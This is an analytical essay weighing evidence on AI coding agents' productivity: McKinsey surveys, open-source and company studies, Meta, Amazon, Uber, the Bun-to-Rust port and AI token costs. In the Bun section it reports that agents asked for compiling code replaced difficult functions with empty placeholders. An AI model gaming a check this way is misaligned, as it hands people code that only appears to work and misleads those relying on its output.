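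The effect on commits is probably smaller for people who write code all day. Demirer and colleagues averaged each developer's percentage change, giving every developer equal weight regardless of how much they wrote. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average change is 55 percent, but their combined commits rise by only 11 percent. Among the most active quarter of developers, who averaged more than 20 commits a week, the three effects add up to 90 percent (21 + 62 + 7), half the headline figure.

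### How the gains shrink on the way to a release

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1 percent from its level before AI. The parameter σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of human effort. The values that best fit the results for code completion are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ is −3. A σ this far below 1 means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

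With code completion, developers changed 3.28 times as many lines. Starting from that figure and applying the formula at each stage gives increases of 54 percent in files, 30 percent in commits, 19 percent in pull requests, 13 percent in projects and 9 percent in releases. The measured increases, in the same order, were 51, 36, 11, 14 and 10 percent. The fit is good, but Demirer and colleagues chose two parameters to match only five numbers, so other models might fit equally well.

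If the model is right, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 percent. Supervised agents raised releases by 20 percent, which suggests, as Demirer and colleagues conclude, that the agents also help with later stages. Like Amdahl's law, the model can explain a smaller gain than expected, but not a loss.

### Whether anyone uses the extra software

The discount fix at the online shop and a change to the color of a button could each be one commit, one pull request and one release, so logs don't show whether 30 percent more releases provide 30 percent more value. Counts of activity across all of GitHub have the same weakness. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that developers uploaded changes 80 percent more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Growth had typically been 15 percent a year. The paper cautions that the increase doesn't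 establish how much usable software developers produced.

Demirer and colleagues looked in app stores for evidence of value. Between 2023 and early 2025, 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month, and by April 2026 the number had risen to about 100,000. Yet the total number of ratings each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

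They conclude that most of the additional apps attracted few or no users. That seems right, but the number of apps with an audience may still have grown. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, the number with at least ten ratings would have risen by a third (2 × 14 ÷ 21 ≈ 1.33). Users also have limited time for new apps, so total use could stay flat even if the apps were as good as before.

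App store data is a poor measure of productivity at most of the companies in McKinsey's survey. A bank's new fraud check, for example, never appears in an app store, and its value depends on how much fraud it prevents. The bank could measure this, but an outside researcher couldn't determine it from the code alone.

### Open-source projects after they adopt agents

Two studies led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University provide the best evidence on whether faster coding lasts. Both compare how projects changed after adopting a tool with how similar projects changed without it. If adopters go from 10 commits a month to 15 while the others go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is three commits a month. This *difference-in-differences* method removes trends that affect both groups, but the estimate can be wrong if the adopters were about to change anyway.

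*Speed at the Cost of Quality*, by He and colleagues, matched 806 projects that had a Cursor settings file to 1,380 that did not. The median project had three contributors. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to agents that submit their own pull requests. It separated 401 projects in which an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that already used AI code editors.

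| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (unclear) | +36% | +3% (unclear) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (unclear) |
| Warnings from automatic code scans | +30% | +18% | +19% (unclear) |
| Code complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Duplicated lines | +7% (unclear) | +8% (unclear) | −1% (unclear) |

"Unclear" means that chance could plausibly explain the result. Cursor's 29 percent average for lines added includes an initial burst, when projects added three to five times as many lines as expected. On average the gain soon faded, but it persisted in months when developers were still editing Cursor's settings file. This supports the explanation that some people lost interest in the tool and that those who kept using it may have gone on working faster.

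Projects that started with agents kept more of their early gain and were still adding more lines than expected after six months. In these records, the decline most similar to the one in McKinsey's survey occurred in projects that already used AI editors. Their activity rose briefly, then fell. By the sixth month, they made about 35 percent fewer commits and added about 61 percent fewer lines than expected.

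Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these larger, more popular projects had already gained what they could from AI and now spent more effort sorting and reviewing the agents' work. This would be an important warning for companies, many of which also used coding assistants before agents. But this group had only 73 comparison projects, and the average effect on lines added could plausibly lie between −35 and +36 percent. Complexity was already unusually high two months before adoption, which suggests that the projects differed from their comparisons from the start. The logs also don't show whether volunteers spent fewer hours on these projects. If they did, output per hour might not have fallen.

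*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found a larger apparent fall, from an average of 19.2 commits per project a month before AI adoption to 7.7 after. These are raw averages, and many open-source projects slow down within months whether or not anyone uses AI. The figures for pull requests may be more informative. Projects opened 6.3 a month, up from 5.1, but merged 3.9, down from 4.1, so the share merged fell from about 80 percent to about 62 percent. Maintainers may have been rejecting more of the changes or falling behind on reviews.

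### Records from inside companies

Employees can't drop a tool or a project as freely as volunteers can, because they have colleagues and deadlines. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

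In the company's figures, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, so pull requests per active day rose from about 1.5 to 2.9. Active days may also have become longer, since the share of activity outside working hours rose from 7 to 11 percent, but longer hours can't explain most of the increase.

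AI may not explain all of it either. Developers who adopted AI early were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have included that difference in AI's estimated effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer with her own past and with colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate of AI's effect is 46 percent. This method still can't rule out that people took up AI just as they were about to become busier or more ambitious.

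The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so people don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the pull request target. But pull requests that fixed bugs rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while those that added features rose to 2.1 times. If many of the fixes repaired faults in AI-written code, part of the measured gain was rework. He and colleagues had no records of when each bug first appeared, so they couldn't check this directly.

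Adoption raised pull requests by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, but the increase in older ones was only 12 percent and could be due to chance. Companies whose engineers mostly maintain old systems might therefore see little benefit, which is consistent with METR's first trial on large, long-established projects.

Reviewers took on much of the extra work. The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The number with no human review therefore rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99 for every 100 pull requests in the earlier period. Automated reviewers checked many of them.

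AI-written pull requests at this company took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. But in public projects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every month of the data. Fewer of the agents' pull requests received any review, so they may have merged faster only because nobody looked closely.

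The company is also unusually favorable to AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on the tools. Studies of more companies found smaller gains. Cursor reports that Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found that companies merged 39 percent more pull requests after Cursor's agent became the default. According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, the result is based on 24 organizations that used Cursor. Another study, cited by He and colleagues, found about 40 percent more pull requests at Microsoft in the weeks when engineers used AI most heavily. However, engineers may also have used AI more in those weeks because they had more work to do.

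*Study: AI Boosted Developer Output by 10%* reports that DX, which sells software for measuring developers' work, found a gain of only about 10 percent across 40 companies between November 2024 and February 2026. DX excluded teams whose members had individual targets for pull requests. Most teams gained between 8 and 12 percent. If the results followed a bell curve around 10 percent with at least half of the teams in that range, the standard deviation would be at most 3 points, and almost no team would have slowed down. The actual results may include more bad cases than a bell curve would predict, and up to half of the teams could be outside the range. Even so, many large falls seem unlikely given these figures.

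DX's figures concern pull requests, but the leaders in McKinsey's survey may have judged their teams by something else. An engineer who spends a morning asking a shop's managers what minimum spend a discount should require does useful work that the repository doesn't record. If her team's extra pull requests lead to more such questions, or to more complaints after release, its director could think the team has slowed down even though its logs show more pull requests.

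### Complexity, faults and security

A team can also work faster by leaving problems for later. In the study of Cursor, much of the rise in warnings came from projects having more code for a scanner to flag. The complexity score, which measures how hard code is to follow, also grows with project size. He and colleagues estimate that Cursor raised complexity by 42 percent overall, and by about 9 percent with project size held constant.

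The records so far show little sign of the extra faults that more complex code should eventually cause. At the software company, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. LeadDev reports that Cursor's users did not revert or fix changes at higher rates, and *From Conversation to Contribution* found no robust rise in bug reports and fixes. These results are reassuring about sudden failures but are weaker evidence about slow damage, since a fault can go unnoticed for longer than the studies lasted, and a company that reviews less of its code may also notice fewer of its faults.

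McKinsey also cites GitClear on duplicated code and Veracode on AI-written code that fails security checks. Duplication matters because an engineer who fixes a fault in one copy has to find the others. GitClear sells tools for analyzing code, and Veracode sells security testing, so both benefit when companies worry about these problems. Their findings could still be right, but the evidence on duplication is mixed. An early GitClear report used data from 2023, before coding agents were in wide use. The two Carnegie Mellon studies, with data up to August and November 2025, found no clear increase in duplicated lines on average, though duplication may have risen modestly among heavy users of Cursor.

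*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) notes that some controlled studies found no significant increase in security vulnerabilities when developers used AI. This is compatible with a high failure rate in code straight from a model, because developers may catch the flaws before release. They are less likely to catch them at a company where a third of changes reach the main code without human review.

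## What companies that gained did differently

McKinsey attributes disappointing results to how companies adopt coding agents. A company that gives its teams agents but changes nothing else gets more code, but the requirements are still vague and the same reviewers have to check the code. According to Relyea and colleagues, companies gain when they first decide which steps agents should take over and then change people's jobs, teams and checks to match.

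The mechanism is plausible, since longer queues and more repairs can lower a team's output. But nearly all of McKinsey's evidence is about why some companies gained a lot, not why others slowed down.

### Transformers, adopters and experimenters

Relyea and colleagues sorted organizations into three groups and reported how common top accelerators were in each. Top accelerators are respondents who saw productivity double in many of their teams.

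| Group | What it did with AI | Top accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Embedded it in workflows and changed roles and ways of working | 40% |
| Adopters | Embedded it in workflows without changing roles | 27% |
| Experimenters | Adopted some tools without embedding them | 17% |

This order fits McKinsey's explanation. But 60 percent of the transformers didn't become top accelerators, and about one in six experimenters became top accelerators without any redesign.

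The shares are hard to reconcile with the survey's other results. Of every 100 directors, 25 were top accelerators. Relyea and colleagues say that 93 percent of top accelerators, or about 23 of those 25, had embedded AI in their workflows, so about two were experimenters. If those two are 17 percent of all experimenters, there were about ten experimenters, and the other 90 directors had embedded AI. At the adopters' rate of 27 percent, those 90 would include about 24 top accelerators, which is more than 23, and any transformers among them would raise that number. Rounding could explain the difference only if there were almost no transformers. More likely, some respondents belonged to none of the three groups, or McKinsey calculated the shares from different sets of people.

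If the figures describe the 173 directors, the groups are small, and the 17 percent would be about three people out of 18. The 13-point difference between transformers and adopters, which is the whole case for changing roles, would have a margin of error of at least 15 points, so chance alone could explain it. With all 334 respondents, the margin would be about 10 points at best, and the difference would be slightly larger than that.

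A real difference still wouldn't show that redesign caused the gains. Companies with more money or better engineers are better able to reorganize, and they would probably have got more out of agents anyway. The gains could also have come first, because a company whose first agents do well has a good reason to rewrite job descriptions around them. The same person also judged both the redesign and its result, and a director who spent six months reorganizing 20 teams has an obvious motive to see a doubling.

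Relyea and colleagues found that respondents whose organizations redesigned their processes before adding AI were more than twice as likely to report productivity gains above 20 percent as those whose organizations layered AI onto existing processes. That order makes it less likely that success with AI came before the redesign, but differences in money or skill could still explain the gains. The article doesn't give the underlying shares, which could be 60 and 28 percent or 6 and 2 percent.

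### Smaller squads, coaching and outcome measures

In top-accelerating organizations, 79 percent of respondents said their squads had shrunk after adopting AI. Nearly 20 percent of the directors in these organizations already worked in teams of one to four people. The article gives no matching figure for other companies, so their squads may have shrunk too.

Smaller squads could as easily be a result of higher productivity as a cause of it. If seven people can now do the work of ten, a company can move the other three elsewhere, and the director would then report both a gain and a smaller squad.

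Embedded coaching, in which experienced AI engineers work inside a team until its habits change, was about 30 percent more common in top-accelerating organizations than in low-accelerating ones. This is a modest difference; if half of the low accelerators had it, 65 percent of the top accelerators would. The gap was much wider for hands-on workshops and one-on-one coaching in McKinsey's November 2025 survey, where 57 percent of top performers had them, compared with 20 percent of bottom performers. Coaching probably helps people learn a new tool, and about 38 percent of respondents in May named lack of time to learn and experiment as a barrier. But coaches are expensive, so the companies that have them also have larger budgets.

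Eighty-six percent of top-accelerating organizations track outcomes such as quality, productivity and speed. Low accelerators rely more on measuring tool use, though the article doesn't say how many of them also track outcomes. Measuring outcomes helps a team see which uses of agents to drop. It also makes a large gain easier to notice and report, so some companies without such measures may have improved more than their directors know.

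The two McKinsey surveys show why lists of top performers' habits should be treated with caution. In November, nearly eight in ten top performers had put AI goals into performance reviews. Among bottom performers, one in ten had done so for developers and none had for product managers. McKinsey recommended the practice. By August, Relyea and colleagues were reporting that organizations with such goals and strong coaching tended not to see meaningful impact if they had not reshaped their workflows.

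### The missing figures on falls

To explain the 30 percent of leaders who reported lower productivity, McKinsey would need to show that falls were rarer among transformers. Relyea and colleagues don't report how the falls were spread over the three groups. If the groups were equal in size, any of these invented patterns would give 30 percent overall and leave the published shares of top accelerators unchanged:

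| Share reporting a fall | Transformers | Adopters | Experimenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign prevents falls | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| Redesign makes no difference to falls | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Redesign causes some falls | 45% | 30% | 15% |

The risks of reorganizing could help explain the last row. Reorganizing takes hours away from features, breaks up teams that worked well and can go wrong. Experimenters use AI the least, so they have less to lose from it. Redesign could therefore increase both the number of companies with large gains and the number whose productivity falls. A survey article that counted only the companies that gained would make redesign look safe.

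### McKinsey's four company cases

Relyea and colleagues support the argument with four companies, only one of which they name.

| Company | What it changed | Reported result | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | Three teams put agents into research, planning, coding and testing | Up to 2.2 times as many pull requests; cycle time cut by up to 3.4 times; building 50–80% more productive | Sonar's teams; the last figure is self-reported |
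| Global bank | Experienced AI engineers joined delivery teams; speed targets entered team objectives | Efficiency gains of 40–80%, after 10–15% from an earlier copilot | Not stated |
| Global technology company | Pods of 8–10 people became teams of 4–6 working with agents | About twice the capacity; development cycles 50–80% shorter | Not stated; an AI reviewer scored the quality of written requirements |
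| Convenience retailer | Automatic checks and agent-written tests became part of every delivery | Up to 30% more speed; half the effort spent fixing defects | Not stated; the retailer's teams reported the fall in defect effort |

McKinsey's survey article omits three qualifications about the Sonar results that appear in its case study, *Capturing AI's full value*. The gains in pull requests are "up to" 2.2 and 3.4 times, the productivity gain is self-reported, and not all of the improvement came from the pilot. Sonar also used its own "front-runner" teams and was already advanced in its use of AI. Its chief executive, Tariq Shaukat, explains success by saying that agents work better on well-structured code, which has little to do with team structure. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point is reasonable, and it would make good code an alternative explanation for the differences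 between companies.

The bank is the most useful of the four because it can be compared with itself over time. Its gain rose from 10–15 percent to 40–80 percent after it reorganized. But it also switched from a copilot to agents that ran overnight, so the reorganization alone may not explain the increase. Teams with speed targets also had a reason to report faster work.

At the technology company, the quality score rose by more than 45 percent, but it measured the quality of user stories, which are short descriptions of what a user needs from the software. An AI reviewer trained on the company's standards scored the stories. If agents helped write them to those same standards, a higher score would be expected and would be weak evidence that customers got better software.

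The bank had a small gain before its redesign, and the article reports no earlier loss at the other three companies, so these cases can't show that redesign turns a loss into a gain. Relyea and colleagues also describe no failed redesigns, although most of their transformers fell short of the top group.

In McKinsey's *AI-powered software development*, McKinsey partner Matt Linderman says that the technology chief of a private-equity-owned software company gave the same redesign task to two full teams working together and to a squad of one product manager and three developers. The squad finished in four days, while the larger group, with four times as many people, took four weeks. Assuming a five-day work week, the squad used 16 person-days and the larger group used 320, or 20 times as many.

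Team structure alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large. Linderman doesn't say how the company picked the four people, whether the 16 had other work to do, or whether the two results were equally good. The comparison also covered only one task. In the same interview, Martin Harrysson says most companies get stuck when they try to extend such results to hundreds or thousands of developers.

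### Cases that McKinsey didn't choose

One company's trouble fits McKinsey's explanation well. According to a New York Times story that The Indian Express republished as *The big bang*, a financial services company went from 25,000 lines of code a month to 250,000 after adopting Cursor, and built up a backlog of a million lines waiting for review. If its reviewers kept reading 25,000 lines a month, the backlog would have reached that size in about four and a half months and would take more than three years to clear. The account comes from the head of StackHawk, a security company that worked with the firm and sells help with this kind of problem. It doesn't show whether the firm delivered less than before.

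Meta is harder for McKinsey to explain, because it did redesign the work. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, a Reuters investigation (Paul, 2026), describes how the company broke up traditional teams into small "pods", replaced the titles of engineer and designer with "builder", and removed layers of management. At least 11 units had pods by June. Relyea and colleagues recommend similar changes and also use the word "builder".

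The results disappointed Meta's leaders. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026) cites internal figures reported by Reuters. Code changes to Meta's platforms and infrastructure rose by 220 percent in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features rose by 36 percent. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40 percent, and the time spent on them rose by 70 percent. Meta declined to comment on the data. In May it stopped planning a second wave of restructuring, but Reuters could not establish why.

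These figures don't amount to a fall in productivity. Unless Meta's engineers worked at least 36 percent more hours, they delivered more feature changes per hour than a year earlier. But the count ignores the harm that incidents did to users. Mark Zuckerberg's diagnosis was that agents had not improved as quickly as he had expected, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*. He blamed the technology, but McKinsey says technology is not what separates the leaders from the rest.

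Meta is a poor test of redesign. Gergely Orosz (2026), in *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, reports that the company laid off about 10 percent of its staff and moved 20 to 30 percent of the engineers in its infrastructure and product teams to producing training data. Some teams lost the people who knew their systems best. Meta also set a target for 65 percent of engineers in one large division to write more than three-quarters of their code with AI, according to People Matters' *Meta sets AI coding targets, with some teams aiming for 75% usage*. McKinsey could fairly reply that it had a different kind of redesign in mind, but its explanation can't be tested if a redesign counts as proper only when it works.

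Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* reports that in March 2026, in response to a series of outages, Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. One outage had closed its shop for nearly six hours. An internal briefing listed new uses of AI that lacked established safeguards as one contributing factor. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* adds that AI tools played a part in only some of the incidents and that Amazon kept using them. Some engineers blamed job cuts for their growing load of incidents, but Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruptions.

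Amazon's rule is also a kind of redesign because it changes who may approve what. It makes outages less likely but gives senior engineers more to review, so it could lower measured productivity even if it is the right decision. Neither Amazon nor Meta gave up agents or reported a fall in productivity.

### Porting Bun to Rust in 11 days

Some large gains may depend more on the task than on the company. Bun, a widely used tool for running and testing JavaScript programs, had about 535,000 lines of code in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. Jarred Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he had agents translate the whole program into Rust in 11 days in May. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code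 would have needed a year.

Sumner, who created Bun, first spent three hours with Anthropic's Claude working out how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and had it write down the rules. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Then up to 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections.

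It went wrong several times. Within two minutes of starting the full run, agents were undoing each other's work because they shared the same files. Later, when Sumner asked for code that would compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code himself. That supports McKinsey's argument for redesigning the process, though there was no team to restructure.

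The job suited agents because Bun already had a precise definition of success. The new version had to behave like the old one, and more than a million automatic checks could test whether it did. Bun's developers had written those tests in TypeScript, a third language, so the tests worked on both versions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor. Because most of the checking was automatic, a failed attempt used tokens rather than an engineer's time, so agents could fail often and still save a great deal of work. The online shop's discount bug had no such definition of success, because nobody had decided what should happen to the minimum spend.

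Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced and the tests missed, all since fixed, including one that made Bun print the name of a package as "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt". The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison found Bun's then unreleased version number in an installed copy.

The gain also looks smaller per dollar than per hour. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Three engineers for a year would cost $255,000 at McKinsey's worldwide average of $85,000 each, although people able to do this job surely earn far more. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the port, so the practical benefit was a better program rather than savings on wages.

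Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a model that Anthropic had not yet released. Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks that others can repeat the method if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code, a very strong set of tests and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. Harrysson says that agents working on their own do best on new programs with few constraints and on rebuilding old software to a well-defined target. Adding features to an existing product fits neither description. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport reports that a senior engineer who wrote to him became more doubtful about agents after features he had generated with Claude Code twice crashed his company's product.

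A company with many jobs like the Bun port would probably do well with agents however it arranged its teams. If such companies are also more likely to redesign, then some of the gains McKinsey's comparison attributes to the redesign are due to the type of work they do.

### A fair test

McKinsey could most easily test its explanation by publishing how many transformers, adopters and experimenters reported falls, and how many people were in each group. If falls were just as common among transformers, that would seriously weaken the explanation. If they were much rarer, that would give it some support.

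A company could run a stronger test by giving agents to all its teams and randomly choosing which ones redesign their work first. Nobody would have to work without AI, so the test would avoid the refusals that damaged METR's second trial. The company would have to define the redesign beforehand, so that it couldn't later dismiss a failure by saying the redesign was done improperly. Someone with no stake in the outcome should measure the results and count the hours spent on training and reorganizing. The trial would need about 120 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 30 to 15 percent in the share of teams whose productivity fell. Few companies have that many teams, so several would have to take part.

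Such a trial would show whether redesign prevents falls among teams with agents. It wouldn't show whether agents caused the falls, or whether clearer requirements and smaller teams would have helped just as much without them. For that, some teams would have to work without agents, as in this invented result:

| Features per 100 hours | Old way of working | Redesigned work |
|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 2.0 | 2.2 |
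| With agents | 1.8 | 2.6 |

These numbers would support McKinsey, because agents lower output by 0.2 features under the old way of working and raise it by 0.4 after a redesign. A trial of only the teams with agents would show that redesign added 0.8 features, but the company could have gained 0.2 of those by redesigning without buying agents.

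## Company AI budgets and the $61 billion of investment

Companies and investors both spend money on coding agents, but for different reasons. A bank that pays to use the agents takes the money from its AI budget, and McKinsey says most companies exceed theirs. An investor who buys shares in the company that makes the agents adds to the $61 billion. Either amount can rise while the other falls. Neither measures productivity, although the bank's AI bill affects what each new feature costs.

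### A survey of 75 people

The 93 percent figure in McKinsey Quarterly's July article represents about 70 people. It comes from McKinsey's Enterprise AI FinOps Survey, which had 75 qualified respondents in five industries in May 2026, according to *60% of agentic AI costs go to response refinement*, an article on the marketing site MarketScale. FinOps, short for financial operations, means tracking and controlling technology costs that vary with use.

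If McKinsey had drawn the 75 respondents at random, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 85 to 97 percent, so even this small sample would support the word "most". A bigger worry is how the respondents were selected, because if "qualified" meant people who manage AI costs, they probably worked at companies whose AI bills were already large enough to need managing.

The 93 percent also includes overruns of any size, for any kind of AI. A company that went 1 percent over budget counts the same as one that spent three times its budget. McKinsey also reports that 62 percent of organizations had moved from experimenting with AI to actively deploying it. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 31 percent had exceeded their budgets while still experimenting (93 − 62). Experiments tend to have small budgets, which a company can exceed without spending much.

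A larger survey found fewer overruns. The consultancy Capgemini surveyed 500 executives in ten countries, at companies with annual revenue of more than $1 billion. CNA's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*, published on 12 November 2026, reports that 59 percent said AI spending over the past year had been significantly above their budgets or expectations, by 24 percent on average. The gap between this figure and McKinsey's 93 percent is too large to be due to chance. But Capgemini counted only overruns that respondents judged significant, so the two surveys could describe similar companies if many of McKinsey's respondents had gone over by only a little.

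Organizations also exceed their budgets for other technology. In Capgemini's *On-Demand tech is on the rise* (2025), 76 percent of organizations had exceeded their budgets for public cloud services (computing rented over the internet), compared with 68 percent for generative AI and 52 percent for software subscriptions. The average cloud overrun was 10 percent. Few people would take the cloud overruns as evidence that cloud services make engineers less productive, and the same reasoning applies to AI.

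### What an overrun can mean

Companies may have overrun their AI budgets because their forecasts were too low. J.R. Storment, who heads the FinOps Foundation, says in TechTarget's *FinOps for AI* that experienced teams usually predict their cloud spending to within 1 to 3 percent. The same article describes organizations whose AI spending reached two to three times the forecast within a year because people adopted the tools faster than expected. In TechTarget's *How CIOs can avoid the AI surprise bill*, Joe Locandro, chief information officer of the software support company Rimini Street, says most of his counterparts at large companies had trouble budgeting for tokens because pricing wasn't clear when they drew up their 2026 budgets.

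Gartner (2026) found that respondents at roughly 11 percent of organizations did not know what their own function had spent on AI in 2025. McKinsey Quarterly estimates that 20 to 30 percent of AI spending often goes unaccounted for because departments and employees buy tools separately. Some companies that believe they are within budget may therefore be over it.

Spending more than planned can also be a good decision. Suppose the online shop budgets $10,000 for agents to fix 100 bugs. The agents do well, so the engineers give them 150 bugs and the bill comes to $12,400. The shop is 24 percent over budget, but its AI cost per bug is about $83 instead of the planned $100. A rival whose engineers found the agents useless and stopped using them would finish the year under budget. This explanation fits McKinsey's State of AI survey, in which Tinkoff and colleagues found that cost limits on coding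 agents were more common among respondents with strong results.

### Why bills rise while tokens get cheaper

An AI bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* cites a Stanford estimate that the price of a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens through 2024, a factor of about 286. But McKinsey also says that a task done by an agent can use roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code. On those figures, a company that moved a job from a chat to an agent over that period would pay about 3.5 times as much for it (1,000 ÷ 286).

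The 1,000 figure appears to come from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* by Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), who ran eight AI models four times on each of 500 real software problems. On average, agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single question about it.

Most of these are input tokens, which the model reads, rather than output tokens, which it writes. A language model doesn't remember earlier steps, so the agent sends it the whole history of the task at every step. If each step adds m tokens to the history, then after n steps the agent has sent

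m × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

tokens in total. With 2,000 new tokens per step, 30 steps come to 930,000 tokens, although only 60,000 of them are new. Sixty steps come to about 3.7 million, so doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the number of tokens.

Vendors reduce this cost by charging less for text the model has recently processed, a practice known as *caching*. McKinsey Quarterly puts the saving on repeated input at up to about 90 percent. At that discount, the 30-step task would cost the same as 147,000 full-price tokens, still about two and a half times the cost of the new text alone.

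McKinsey attributes about 60 percent of the cost of an agent's task to refinement, which means checking, repairing and rechecking the first answer. The figure probably comes from *Tokenomics* (2026), a preliminary study of ChatDev by Salim, Latendresse and colleagues. ChatDev is a system in which several AI agents play different roles in a software team, and repeated code review between them used most of the tokens. Other systems may divide the work differently. When Bai and colleagues analyzed one model's work on their 500 problems, fixing and testing code took up about half of the steps, and exploring the code another 30 percent. Refinement can also save engineers work, since they don't have to find the mistakes an agent finds itself.

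McKinsey's warning that the same task can cost 30 times more from one run to the next describes an extreme case. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared ten runs per task and found that input tokens typically varied by a factor of about 2.5.

Even large differences in cost between runs should mostly cancel out over a month. Suppose a company gives agents 10,000 separate tasks a month, and the standard deviation of a task's cost is three times its average. The standard deviation of the monthly bill would then be 3 percent of its average (3 ÷ √10,000). Random variation matters to a team that runs a few big jobs, but it can't explain why hundreds of large companies overspent by 24 percent on average. Growth in use and changes in pricing are more plausible causes.

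Using more tokens doesn't reliably produce better work. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then leveled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Agents also used more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved, probably because they lack a reliable way to detect when to give up. The models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the latest, and newer ones may waste fewer tokens.

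Vendors have also changed how they charge. Many used to sell a flat monthly subscription per user, which hid the cost of heavy use. According to *CEOs stung by surprise costs begin scaling back AI initiatives*, an article on the trade site Consultancy.uk, Anthropic and OpenAI moved some services to usage-based billing early in 2026. A company's bill could therefore rise even if its engineers did the same work with the same agents. AI vendors also keep some of the savings from cheaper computing as higher profit margins, Lari Hämäläinen of McKinsey said in an online session that Estrada covered.

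### Uber's budget

Uber used up its annual AI budget in the first four months of 2026, according to Mint's *Uber's AI bill got so high that it is now limiting Claude*. Uber's chief technology officer blamed a surge in the use of coding tools, particularly Claude Code, and said that the company was "back to the drawing board".

Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month for each coding tool. Employees can check their spending on a dashboard and ask for more. This generous limit comes to $18,000 a year per tool, which is 21 percent of the $85,000 that McKinsey assumes an average engineer costs worldwide, or 6 percent for an engineer who costs $300,000. Most employees probably spend less than the limit.

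At Uber, 95 percent of engineers used AI every month, and the company's own background agent was writing 1,800 code changes a week. Andrew Macdonald, the chief operating officer, said that Claude Code had been used for 25 percent of commits in the previous quarter, but that he couldn't connect such numbers to 25 percent more useful features for customers.

Claude Code's 25 percent share of commits was unlikely to translate directly into a rise in output. If those commits had all been in addition to what engineers were already writing, total commits would have risen by a third (25 ÷ 75). If engineers would otherwise have written them all by hand, the total would not have changed, though the engineers might have gained time for other things. Macdonald thought Uber might well be shipping more, and he complained that he couldn't tell, not that productivity had fallen.

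Mills (2026) reported in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, for the news site Axios, that by late August Uber had lowered its AI costs while its use of AI kept rising. The spring overrun was therefore partly due to how Uber bought and used AI, and was not an unavoidable cost of having agents write code.

### AI spending and the cost of a feature

An AI bill can turn a gain in output per hour into a loss in output per dollar. Let c be AI spending as a share of labor costs, and g the gain in output from the same engineers working the same hours. The cost of each unit of output, compared with its cost before AI, is

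(1 + c) ÷ (1 + g)

The cost falls only if g is larger than c. The table shows the change in cost per unit for the gains in the survey by Relyea and colleagues (3 percent for most engineers, 55 percent for the top fifth and 13.4 percent overall), with AI spending up to their limit of 20 percent of labor costs:

| AI spending as a share of labor costs | 3% gain in output | 13.4% gain | 55% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
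| 2% | −1% | −10% | −34% |
| 10% | +7% | −3% | −29% |
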